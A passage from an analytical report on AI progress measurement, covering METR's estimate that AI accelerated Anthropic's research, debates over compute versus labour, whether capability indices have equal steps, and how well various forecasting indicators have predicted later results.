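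Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considers for the lower figure of 1.4 across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do, in which case its own trend may be more reliable than the figure for all developers.

The shape of the trend is also uncertain. Mowshowitz reports that adding unreleased models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the released models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The jump came with Mythos, a new and larger family of models. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, finds that METR's data fit quite well with both a jump at Mythos and a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues against a jump alone. A jump could be the one-off effect of a larger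 model, whereas faster research should produce a steeper trend.

METR rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the speed-up. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at the current pace, but thinks other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the example of reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers and made progress easier without more research effort.

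Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold that depends on why progress speeds up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and that automation, rather than more compute or other inputs, must plausibly be the reason. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, thinks it already has.

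In an earlier, more cautious public statement in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

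### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

If the overall rate of progress doubles while training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast as before. For example, if training compute adds 0.7 orders of magnitude of effective compute a year and algorithms add 1.0, the total is 1.7. Doubling that rate requires 3.4 orders of magnitude a year. Training compute still adds 0.7, so algorithms must add 2.7.

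Cotra uses this reasoning to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. She estimates that algorithmic progress has sped up two- to threefold. She treats labour and research compute as about equally important, so she concludes that labour must have risen by the square of the speed-up, or four- to ninefold. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the figure may now be about ten. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report, although people often misjudge how much AI helps them. In an early-2025 METR experiment, AI made programmers about 20% slower, but they thought it had made them about 20% faster.

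Cotra's calculation leaves out any extra research compute that Anthropic used because of AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that there should have been a lot of it. When researchers can produce more ideas, the compute to test those ideas becomes more valuable. In Greenblatt's model, one more unit of research compute adds progress proportional to

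0.45 × (labour / research compute)^0.55.

If AI multiplies labour by *K*, this value stays above its old level until research compute has also risen *K*-fold. A company that can buy compute at a constant price should therefore increase labour and compute together. Labour then gets 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% attributes 44% to AI and 36% to research compute, with 20% left for other causes.

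The price of compute is the weakest part of the argument. Anthropic has to find more chips or divert them from training and customers, and both options may get more expensive as it needs more. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary, reports that Tadepalli acknowledges this. He calculates that AI would account for 80% of the credit only if the cost of an extra unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold with each doubling of compute.

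Davidson instead writes that only labour has accelerated and the growth of compute has not, so the speed-up rules out the strongest claims that research cannot go faster without more compute. But a shortage of compute could still slow research later, and the Transformer's growing advantage at larger scales suggests that some new methods may work only at those scales.

Total spending does not settle the disagreement. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* covers computation for customers as well as for research. Even if the total stayed on its old trend, Anthropic could have moved compute from other uses into experiments.

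The two accounts imply very different amounts of help from AI. The table below uses Greenblatt's exponents and the growth rates above to show what would make overall progress 1.9 times as fast. Both inputs are expressed relative to their earlier trends, and the calculation assumes that AECI rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute.

| Research compute | Labour needed | Labour's share of the gain in research pace |
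|---|---|---|
| On its earlier trend | 5.4× | 100% |
| Twice its earlier trend | 3.1× | 66% |
| Rises in step with labour | 2.5× | 55% |

If algorithmic efficiency normally grows threefold a year instead of tenfold, the figure in the first row rises to more than eightfold. All three rows produce the same pace of progress, so the pace alone is not enough to tell which row is right.

An independent estimate of labour could help separate these effects. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that each contributor added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), also at METR, tries to infer the true gain. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the other half. If output is the product of code and other work,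 each raised to the power 0.5, then output has risen by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8.

This result hardly depends on how well coding and other work substitute for each other. If they are poor substitutes, researchers who can code faster spend more of their time on other work. To write eight times as much code, they must then code 23 times as fast, and their total output rises to 2.75 times what it was. If the two are good substitutes, researchers spend most of their time coding, so they need to code only 4.8 times as fast, and their total output rises to 2.9 times what it was.

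The quality of the code matters more. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for their tasks with AI as without it. Dividing the eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 reduces it to 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up unimportant code more than important code, output rises only 1.8- to 2.1-fold. Researchers may also use AI to write programs that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. But AI probably helps with other work too, and a gain of 30% there would raise the basic estimate to 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5, though some of his METR colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

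The second quarter of 2026 is close to the middle of the period in which METR measured the 1.9-fold speed-up. If Kwa is right, AI's help with research labour was too small to explain the speed-up unless research compute also rose well above its earlier trend. This supports Tadepalli's account, but only weakly, because the code figure is hard to interpret. Alternatively, the true speed-up might be smaller than 1.9-fold. With research compute on its old trend, a 2.8-fold gain in labour would make algorithmic progress about 1.8 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast, which is close to METR's estimate of 1.4 across all developers.

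Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic increased its research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, then the gains from both can be attributed to AI, since neither would have happened without it. METR's 80% and Tadepalli's split could then both be right. But a regulator who limited research compute would prevent much of the gain however good the AI was, and Tadepalli argues that his result supports such limits.

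### Data that would decide

The most useful missing figure is Anthropic's monthly compute use for experiments since early 2024, excluding final training runs and customer use. If it stayed on its earlier trend, Tadepalli's explanation fails, and if it rose as fast as labour, Cotra's estimate of the help from AI is too high. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report how they allocate compute and how much of their research AI performs. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data. Settling the dispute would require past figures as well as current ones, because it is about what changed after October 2025.

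Experiments could measure AI's help more directly than surveys or lines of code. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour results of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot compared two models on a single task with a clear measure of success, so it does not show how much either model helps compared with no AI, or how well either helps people choose what to study.

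A larger experiment could vary research compute as well. If some teams had twice as many chips, some had better AI and others had both, the results would show how much each contributes and how well one can replace the other. The teams would need to work for months on problems without obvious answers, or the experiment would mostly measure coding speed.

The best test of the effect of training scale would be to train old and new methods on the same data at several much larger sizes. This would show whether the Transformer's advantage keeps growing, as Gundlach and his colleagues predict. It would be expensive, because an LSTM would need hundreds of times as much compute to perform as well as a 2023 Transformer.

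## Do equal steps on a capability scale mean equal progress?

People who disagree about what sped up Anthropic's research all assume that it did speed up. METR inferred the speed-up from the slope of a capability index. That inference holds only if a one-point gain near the top of the index represents as much progress as a one-point gain lower down. Most claims that AI progress has accelerated or stalled depend on a similar assumption.

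The two best-known capability measures already give different pictures of recent progress. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises along a nearly straight line, by about 14 points a year, while the longest time horizon grows exponentially. Yet both describe the same models. If 5 points of ECI correspond to one doubling of the horizon, as they did when Epoch AI launched the index, 14 points multiply the horizon by 2^(14/5), or about seven. Suppose the best model starts with an ECI of 130 and a horizon of ten minutes:

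| | ECI | Gain | Time horizon | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 130 | – | 10 minutes | – |
| After one year | 144 | 14 points | 70 minutes | 1 hour |
| After two years | 158 | 14 points | 8 hours | 7 hours |

The second year brings as much progress as the first when measured on the ECI, but seven times as much when measured in working time. The two measures rank the models identically, and the ECI is roughly the logarithm of working time. Taking a logarithm can change which of two increases is larger, unlike converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. So at most one of the two measures can be an interval scale of capability, and the test results do not show which.

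### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI describes the ECI scale as linear. In theory, a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, and a steeper slope means faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for a steeper slope in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning programs. A constant doubling time counts as steady progress when the horizon is measured by its logarithm, but would count as acceleration if it were measured in hours.

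The study fits eight curves to each measure. Three consist of straight lines: a single line, a line that may bend once, and separate lines for reasoning models and all other models. The other five steepen gradually, and the most extreme is a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date. A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earliest results, measured its errors on later ones, then added another result and repeated. It mainly compared errors in predictions up to six months ahead.

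Separate trend lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best on three of the measures, while a single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. On those three measures, reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, reasoning models improve by 14 points a year on the ECI and other models by 6. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their trend line began 4.7 points above the line for other models, equal to about nine months of progress at the other models' rate.

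Epoch AI acknowledges several limits to its study. Some of the gradually steepening curves also predicted well, so the study cannot give a precise growth rate. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models by rewarding correct ones, so other abilities may not have sped up. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could miss a real change.

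The dates do not perfectly fit the explanation that reasoning models sped up progress. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts a 90% acceleration of the ECI in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a 40% acceleration of the time horizon in October. Models without reasoning training had not improved steadily. In Epoch AI's data, their best score rose by only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11 points over the next twelve months. Either progress had sped up before reasoning models arrived or GPT-4's score is too high. The 90% interval for that score runs from 121 to 130, so the first year's gain could have been several points larger.

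*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also finds that scores rose 1.95 times as fast after April 2024. But when its method was tested on simulated data with steady progress, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The later study's comparison of predictions is stronger evidence, though it too assumes that the scales have equal steps.

### What sets the size of a unit

In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, accepts that these measures rank models fairly well but objects to treating the gaps between scores as amounts of progress.

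The ECI assumes that a benchmark score follows an S-shaped curve as capability rises. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 50% to 88% takes 2 units of capability, and going from 88% to 98% takes almost 2 more. If the score instead rose in a straight line until it reached 100%, the second gain would be only about a quarter as large as the first, because it covers 10 percentage points instead of 38. The two curves fit the data almost equally well. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the S-shaped curve explains 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line explains 86.8%.

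Lewis expects a different curve to change the gaps between particular models but not the broad trend. He worries more about the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, which the fitting method can only shift or stretch. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks should share a shape. Without the assumption that they do, the scores determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

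The effect of one unit of capability depends on the benchmark's slope. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an extra unit multiplies a model's odds of a correct answer by e, or about 2.7. On one with a slope of 4, it multiplies them by e^4, or about 55. Even if all slopes were equal, the unit would measure success on test questions and not the ability behind it. If one student answers six of ten mathematics questions correctly and another answers four, their odds are 3:2 and 2:3. The first student's odds are 2.25 times as high, but that doesn't mean the student is 2.25 times as good at mathematics.

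The size of a step on a capability scale does not always match how impressive the progress seems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at about 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 1 unit, although many people found the second less impressive. The paper suggests that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made that step feel smaller, or that sparse data distorted the early scores. Lewis finds the mismatch unsurprising because the sizes of the steps depend on the statistical assumptions.

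### How new tests could produce a bend

People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the tests change as the models do. Lewis calculates that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep if he removes the ECI's penalty on extreme values. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strong.

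Suppose capability rises by one unit in a year. A model that starts at 50% reaches 73% on a benchmark with a slope of 1, but 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 2. If the fitting method wrongly assigned the second benchmark a slope of 1, the gain would look like 2 units, and progress would seem to have doubled when that benchmark came into use. The ECI estimates each slope separately to avoid this error, but it can distinguish a steep benchmark from a fast-improving model only by assuming that all benchmarks follow the same type of curve.

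A change in what the benchmarks test is harder to correct. If newer benchmarks lean toward reasoning, the index gradually measures a different mix of abilities, and reasoning models rise on the index partly because more of the tests measure what they do well.

METR's tasks could cause a similar problem. About a quarter are very short, single actions, and most of the rest have many steps. Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 90% to 95% raises its chance of getting ten steps in a row right from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement on single steps can therefore raise scores on long tasks much faster than on short ones. Lewis finds that models' overall scores began to rise faster at about 25%, roughly where models had finished the short tasks and were starting on the long ones. METR fits one curve per model across both kinds of task, which cannot account for this difference.

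The 2024 bends in the ECI and the time horizon could therefore both come from their tests, even if models were improving steadily. WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is a single benchmark with a fairly low slope and shows no bend. But Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be steeper, and the ECI may handle them correctly. Older benchmarks may also appear to have low slopes only because most of the models tested on them score close to the maximum.

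### Is an hour a unit of ability?

Time has a true zero and a unit that everyone understands. This is partly why Vaintrob (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, is more comfortable with time horizons than with most benchmark scores. An hour is certainly a good unit for the length of a task, but Lewis doubts that it is a good unit for ability. He suggests that the time a person needs is proportional to

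10^(difficulty − ability).

Psychologists who study how long people take to answer test questions find that each equal step in difficulty multiplies the time by roughly the same factor. If this also holds for METR's tasks, AI that masters equal steps of difficulty each year will have an exponentially growing time horizon. The exponential growth would then come from how people's working time increases with difficulty, and AI's ability could be rising at a constant rate.

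His example compares Claude Opus 4.5, which had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes, with Opus 4.6, which came out ten weeks later and had a 50% horizon of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the gain of 426 minutes would be larger than all the progress in AI from its beginnings to Opus 4.5. In Epoch AI's data, the same step is 5 points of ECI, a quarter of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Opus 4.6's horizon is very uncertain, but a better estimate would not remove the oddity, because anything that doubles repeatedly gains as much in each doubling as in its whole previous history.

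Someone who wants to know how much paid work AI could do may still prefer a scale in hours, because employers often pay by the hour. But the length of the longest task a model can do is only loosely related to the value of its work. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad overall, because people already care about money and jobs.

### How well the replies work

The ECI's defenders can cite several robustness checks. Epoch AI repeated its study with four versions of the data. In one, it drew straight lines between successive record scores so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* refits the index on 100 random selections of benchmarks. The best score rises by 0.55 units a year when all the benchmarks are used, and by between 0.43 and 0.64 in 95% of the selections. The paper also compares recent benchmarks on which developers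 publish their own scores with recent ones on which they do not. Estimated capabilities are only 0.12 units higher on the first group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These checks make it unlikely that a few odd models or a single benchmark produced the upward trend. They are weaker evidence about the bend, because the random selections test the average rate of progress and each one would contain much the same shift toward reasoning.

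Agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is also weaker support than it looks. The ECI closely tracks the logarithm of the horizon, but any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. If one were a rescaled version of the other, both should bend at the same time and by the same proportion. Epoch AI's earlier estimates of the two bends differed, at 90% in April and 40% in October, though both are uncertain. Vaintrob adds that benchmarks are not very independent, so 20 with the same trend might be worth only about three separate pieces of evidence.

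A more practical defence is that the ECI allows good forecasts. In Epoch AI's data, a straight line through the record scores that reasoning models set in 2024 and 2025 gives 160.7 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that day, scored 162.5. This is a good reason to use the scale, since a straight line is easy to extend. But successful forecasts cannot show that the steps are equal, because someone who converted every score to an exponential scale could extend the matching curve and make the same prediction.

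In November 2026 Epoch AI announced a new statistical method for the ECI that gives better-justified error margins. Those margins show how precisely the index places a model on its scale, but not whether the scale has equal steps.

### What ordering alone can show

Many useful questions do not need an interval scale:

| Question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| Which of two models is better at a kind of task? | Ordering |
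| When did AI first reach a certain score? | Ordering and dates |
| How many months is one company behind another? | Ordering and dates |
| How much less compute now achieves an old score? | Ordering and FLOP |
| Did AI improve more this year than last year? | Equal steps |
| How far has AI come toward human level? | Equal steps and agreed end points |

If a company reaches an ECI of 150 eight months after the leader did, it was eight months behind at that level, and any scale that ranks models in the same order gives the same lag. Estimates of algorithmic efficiency can also avoid the need for equal units by comparing the compute that different models need for the same score. Speeds can be compared over the same part of the scale too, so a company that goes from 140 to 150 in nine months has improved faster over that range than one that takes fourteen. Comparing the step from 140 to 150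 with the step from 150 to 160 does require equal units.

People can also make rough comparisons without a proper interval scale. In Lewis's example, Iceland is more democratic than the United States, which is more democratic than North Korea, and the second gap is clearly larger than the first. Similarly, a very large acceleration in AI would be convincing even on an imperfect scale.

The 2024 acceleration, from 6 to 14 points a year, is not that large. If it came entirely from the scale, a point gained by a reasoning model would represent about 43% as much progress as a point gained by an earlier model. The benchmarks changed enough to make a distortion of that size possible. Progress in mathematics and programming probably did speed up, since developers had found a new way to train models for those subjects, but the evidence does not establish that it became two or three times as fast.

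### The comparison with thermometers

Early thermometer makers had a similar problem. They could mark the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the distance between them into equal degrees. But mercury and alcohol expand slightly differently, so thermometers that agreed at the marked points disagreed elsewhere. Nobody could check which liquid expanded evenly without already having a reliable thermometer.

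Hasok Chang's history *Inventing Temperature* describes how physicists solved this problem for temperature through repeated comparison and correction. In the 1840s Henri Victor Regnault found that mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed, while air thermometers agreed much better, so he preferred air. Physicists later used thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any particular substance.

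The ECI also has two fixed points, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Two indexes could match at both points and still give different scores to a model halfway between. Researchers could copy Regnault by building several indexes from separate sets of benchmarks and checking whether they give the same gaps between models. Different gaps would mean that at least one index is distorted, but matching gaps wouldn't rule out a distortion that all the indexes share.

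Lewis thinks AI will be harder to measure than temperature. Most thermometers disagreed only slightly, but the ECI and the time horizon differ as much as a straight line and an exponential. AI also has few reference points outside the tests, and no accepted theory of intelligence to define the unit.

### How to settle the 2024 question

Researchers could find out whether progress sped up in 2024 without a perfect scale. The best experiment would give every leading model since 2022 the same tasks, from very easy to very hard, with the same mix of knowledge, reasoning and programming at each level. The tasks at each level would also have to distinguish between models about equally well. If the trend still steepened in 2024 under several plausible curves, a change in the tests could not be the reason. If it did not, most of the apparent acceleration probably came from the tests.

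An easier check would be to refit the ECI using, for each model, only benchmarks that existed before its release. Lewis expects the bend to shrink slightly but remain, and he would not treat that as proof of a real acceleration. If the bend disappeared, that would not rule out an acceleration, because scores based on fewer benchmarks are noisier and can hide a real change.

Researchers can also test whether an apparent acceleration is real by looking at companies that lag behind the leaders. A distortion in the scale affects every model that reaches a certain score, regardless of when, while a real acceleration starts at a certain date. If the slower companies' progress also appeared to speed up at the score where the leaders' trend bent, even if they reached it a year later, the scale would be the likely cause. Researchers would have to account for when each company adopted reasoning training,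 because adopting it late could also delay a real acceleration.

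## Which indicators have forecast well?

Researchers can test an indicator by the forecasts people make with it, even if nobody knows whether the steps on its scale are equal. If people who use one indicator keep predicting later results correctly and people who use another keep getting them wrong, the first indicator deserves more trust. So far, most of the forecasts researchers can check are about nearer events than human-level AI, such as the next year's test scores.

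### Expert judgment

The oldest method is to ask experts for a date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI made since the 1950s, of which 95 implied a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The experts' dates varied widely and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often expected AI in 15 to 25 years. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the joke that forecasters expect AI just before their own deaths.

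One correct date would be weak evidence of skill, because someone who always says "in 20 years" will eventually be right. The database probably also contains too many optimists, since people who think AI is near have more reason to publish a date. But Armstrong and Sotala argue that the task itself does not suit experts, because someone who predicts AI in 20 years has to wait 20 years to find out whether the forecast was right, rather than a day, as a weather forecaster does.

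Newer surveys have not been much steadier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a large survey of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before, so at least one of the two medians must be badly wrong. The surveyed researchers put the full automation of labour in 2116, and rewording a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

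Robin Hanson tried to get around the problem by asking about the past. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the previous 20 years, which they had seen for themselves. The typical answer was 5% to 10%. If a subfield has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and keeps the same pace, the time remaining is

20 × (1 − *f*)/*f* years,

or 380 years for 5% and 180 years for 10%.

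The result depends heavily on the assumption of a constant pace. At 10% in 20 years, a subfield covers 0.5% of the distance each year. If the pace then doubles every ten years, the time *t* needed for the remaining 90% satisfies

0.5% × (10/ln 2) × (2^(*t*/10) − 1) = 90%,

which gives about 37 years instead of 180.

Between 2012, when Hanson published his own estimate, and 2026, AI would have covered only another 3.5% to 7% of the distance to human level at his rate. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 on the 100-point scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, in less than two and a half years. Even without the ten points for vision and hearing, that gain would take 40 to 80 years at Hanson's rate. The two scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but forecasts of several centuries now look far too long. The researchers may have described the past correctly and still misled anyone who assumed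 the pace would not change. They also had to judge how far away human level was, which is much of what a forecaster wants to find out.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

Extending a trend needs less judgment. The trend that Kwa and colleagues published in March 2025 starts at 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, and doubles every seven months. After *m* months, the forecast is

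50 × 2^(*m*/7) minutes.

By April 2026, 14 months later, the horizon should have doubled twice, to 3.3 hours. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced that month, had a horizon of more than 16 hours.

Kwa and colleagues had noticed that growth seemed faster from 2024, with a doubling about every four months, but they had data for only a handful of models. The table compares both rates with METR's later estimates.

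| Model | Forecast, 7-month doubling | Forecast, 4-month doubling | METR's estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 1.5 hours | 2.4 hours | 3.4 hours (1.9–6.8) |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 2.2 hours | 4.7 hours | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2.7 hours | 6.7 hours | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.0 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) |
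| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3.3 hours | 9.4 hours | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) |

All five forecasts from the seven-month trend fall below METR's intervals, and all five from the four-month trend fall inside them. The intervals are wide, so the second result is weaker evidence than the first. METR changed its tasks in January 2026, after the forecasts, but this explains little of the gap, because when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks, most of the results were within the old intervals.

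Some people expected even faster growth and were wrong too. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over two hours. METR did not measure a horizon above eight hours until Opus 4.6, six months later.

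Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, did not do much better when forecasting over a shorter period. According to gentic.news (2026), in early May 2026 they expected the longest 80% horizon to reach three to four hours by the end of the year, and Mythos reached that range the same month. METR's estimate for the early version is 3.1 hours, just above the bottom of the range, with an interval from 1.6 to 6.7 hours.

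The time horizon has therefore been useful for predicting that steady exponential growth would continue, but much less useful for predicting its rate. In March 2025, a forecaster could extrapolate from six years of data or from only the most recent year. The most recent year gave the better forecast, but the data then available did not guarantee that it would.

### Predicting one test from others

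The Epoch Capabilities Index has a short but good record. A straight line through earlier record scores predicted Claude Fable 5's score to within two points. The underlying capability score also predicts time horizons better than single benchmarks do. When Ho and his co-authors fitted the relationship to 60% of the models and predicted the rest, the score explained 85% of the variation in time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. The predicted models included older ones, so the test partly measures how well the score fills gaps between known results.

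Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, made a genuine forecast with the same method. On 7 April, a month before METR published its estimate, Donahue took Mythos's benchmark results and the relationship between scores and horizons in 14 earlier models:

| | Donahue's forecast | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | about 16 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 80% horizon | 2.7 hours | 3.1 hours |

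This was an excellent result but a weak test of the method. Six curves fitted to a larger set of 19 models gave forecasts from 7.7 to 27 hours, and five of the six fall within METR's interval. A guess that Mythos would match Opus 4.6's 12 hours would also have fallen within it. Donahue also already had Mythos's scores on other tests. Predicting a model that does not exist yet would require forecasting those scores too.

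Test scores may also predict other test scores much better than they predict real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from the ECI with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR times people who are new to a project, and they take much longer than experienced staff. If OpenAI's figures reflect how long its own staff take, the same task would count as much shorter. A constant 33-fold gap would also be a lag of only about 20 months, or five doublings at four months each. A difference in growth rate is more serious, and Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew dramatically more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that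 continues, a forecaster could keep predicting METR's results correctly but be further off about research work each year.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, combines several indicators in one model. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. The group's model starts with projections of the leading developer's compute and staff. Research labour and research compute produce better algorithms, which raise effective compute. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more of the coding and gets better at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. Both add to research labour, and the cycle repeats.

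The model requires an estimate of how much effective compute each milestone needs. One milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group first estimated this requirement by extending the time-horizon trend to the horizon it thought such an AI would need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows which horizon is long enough, or whether any finite horizon is, and people disagree strongly about how much the trend will speed up.

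These judgments can move the date by more than a year. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, and Daniel Kokotajlo cut the required horizon from three years of human work to one. A simplified calculation shows the effect, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and a trend that starts at Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching three years of work takes nine doublings, or 49 months at the old rate, which gives March 2030. Reaching one year takes 7.4 doublings, or 31 months at 4.25 months each, which gives September 2028. Kokotajlo's actual median moved by a similar amount, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

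In August the group added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the amount by which uplift exceeds 1 doubles every *d* months. If uplift is now *U* and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *A*, the wait is

*d* × log₂((*A* − 1)/(*U* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's middle values were *U* = 2, *d* = 5 and *A* = 20, which give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. But estimates of *U*, the current uplift, varied widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4. The date moves to May 2029 if *U* is 1.2 and to September 2027 if it is 4.

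All three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had chosen the parameters for each method. Each author also chose how much weight to give each method, and did not base those weights on the methods' track records. Their median dates for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

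### Why the forecasts shortened

Three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates much earlier, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast, with AI responsible for 80% of the gain. From this they inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast (roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

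All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if companies do not deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

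Several calculations support the new dates:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Automation of Anthropic's research tasks keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of AI's help keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

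The first method runs the model many times with different parameters and discards every run that does not match METR's finding. This is a standard way to learn from new data, but here it keeps only a small fraction of the runs, and those use combinations of parameters that the authors had thought unlikely. If the model's structure is wrong, the remaining runs could match November's figure by accident and still predict badly. The authors considered several explanations for the model's failure but could not reach a firm conclusion. Requiring the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May as well makes the predicted date later.

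The update also depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. If the overall speed-up were 1.3, near the low end of what METR considers plausible, AI's contribution would be only about 1.24-fold, which is much closer to the model's prediction.

Whether *AI 2027* was too fast or too slow depends on the indicator. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. In November, the estimated speed-up of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario.

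### Choosing what to watch

Sarma and colleagues conclude that no single measure is good enough and recommend following several imperfect ones. Their review, which language models drafted and the researchers checked and revised, gives different reasons for watching different indicators:

| Indicator | Reason to follow it |
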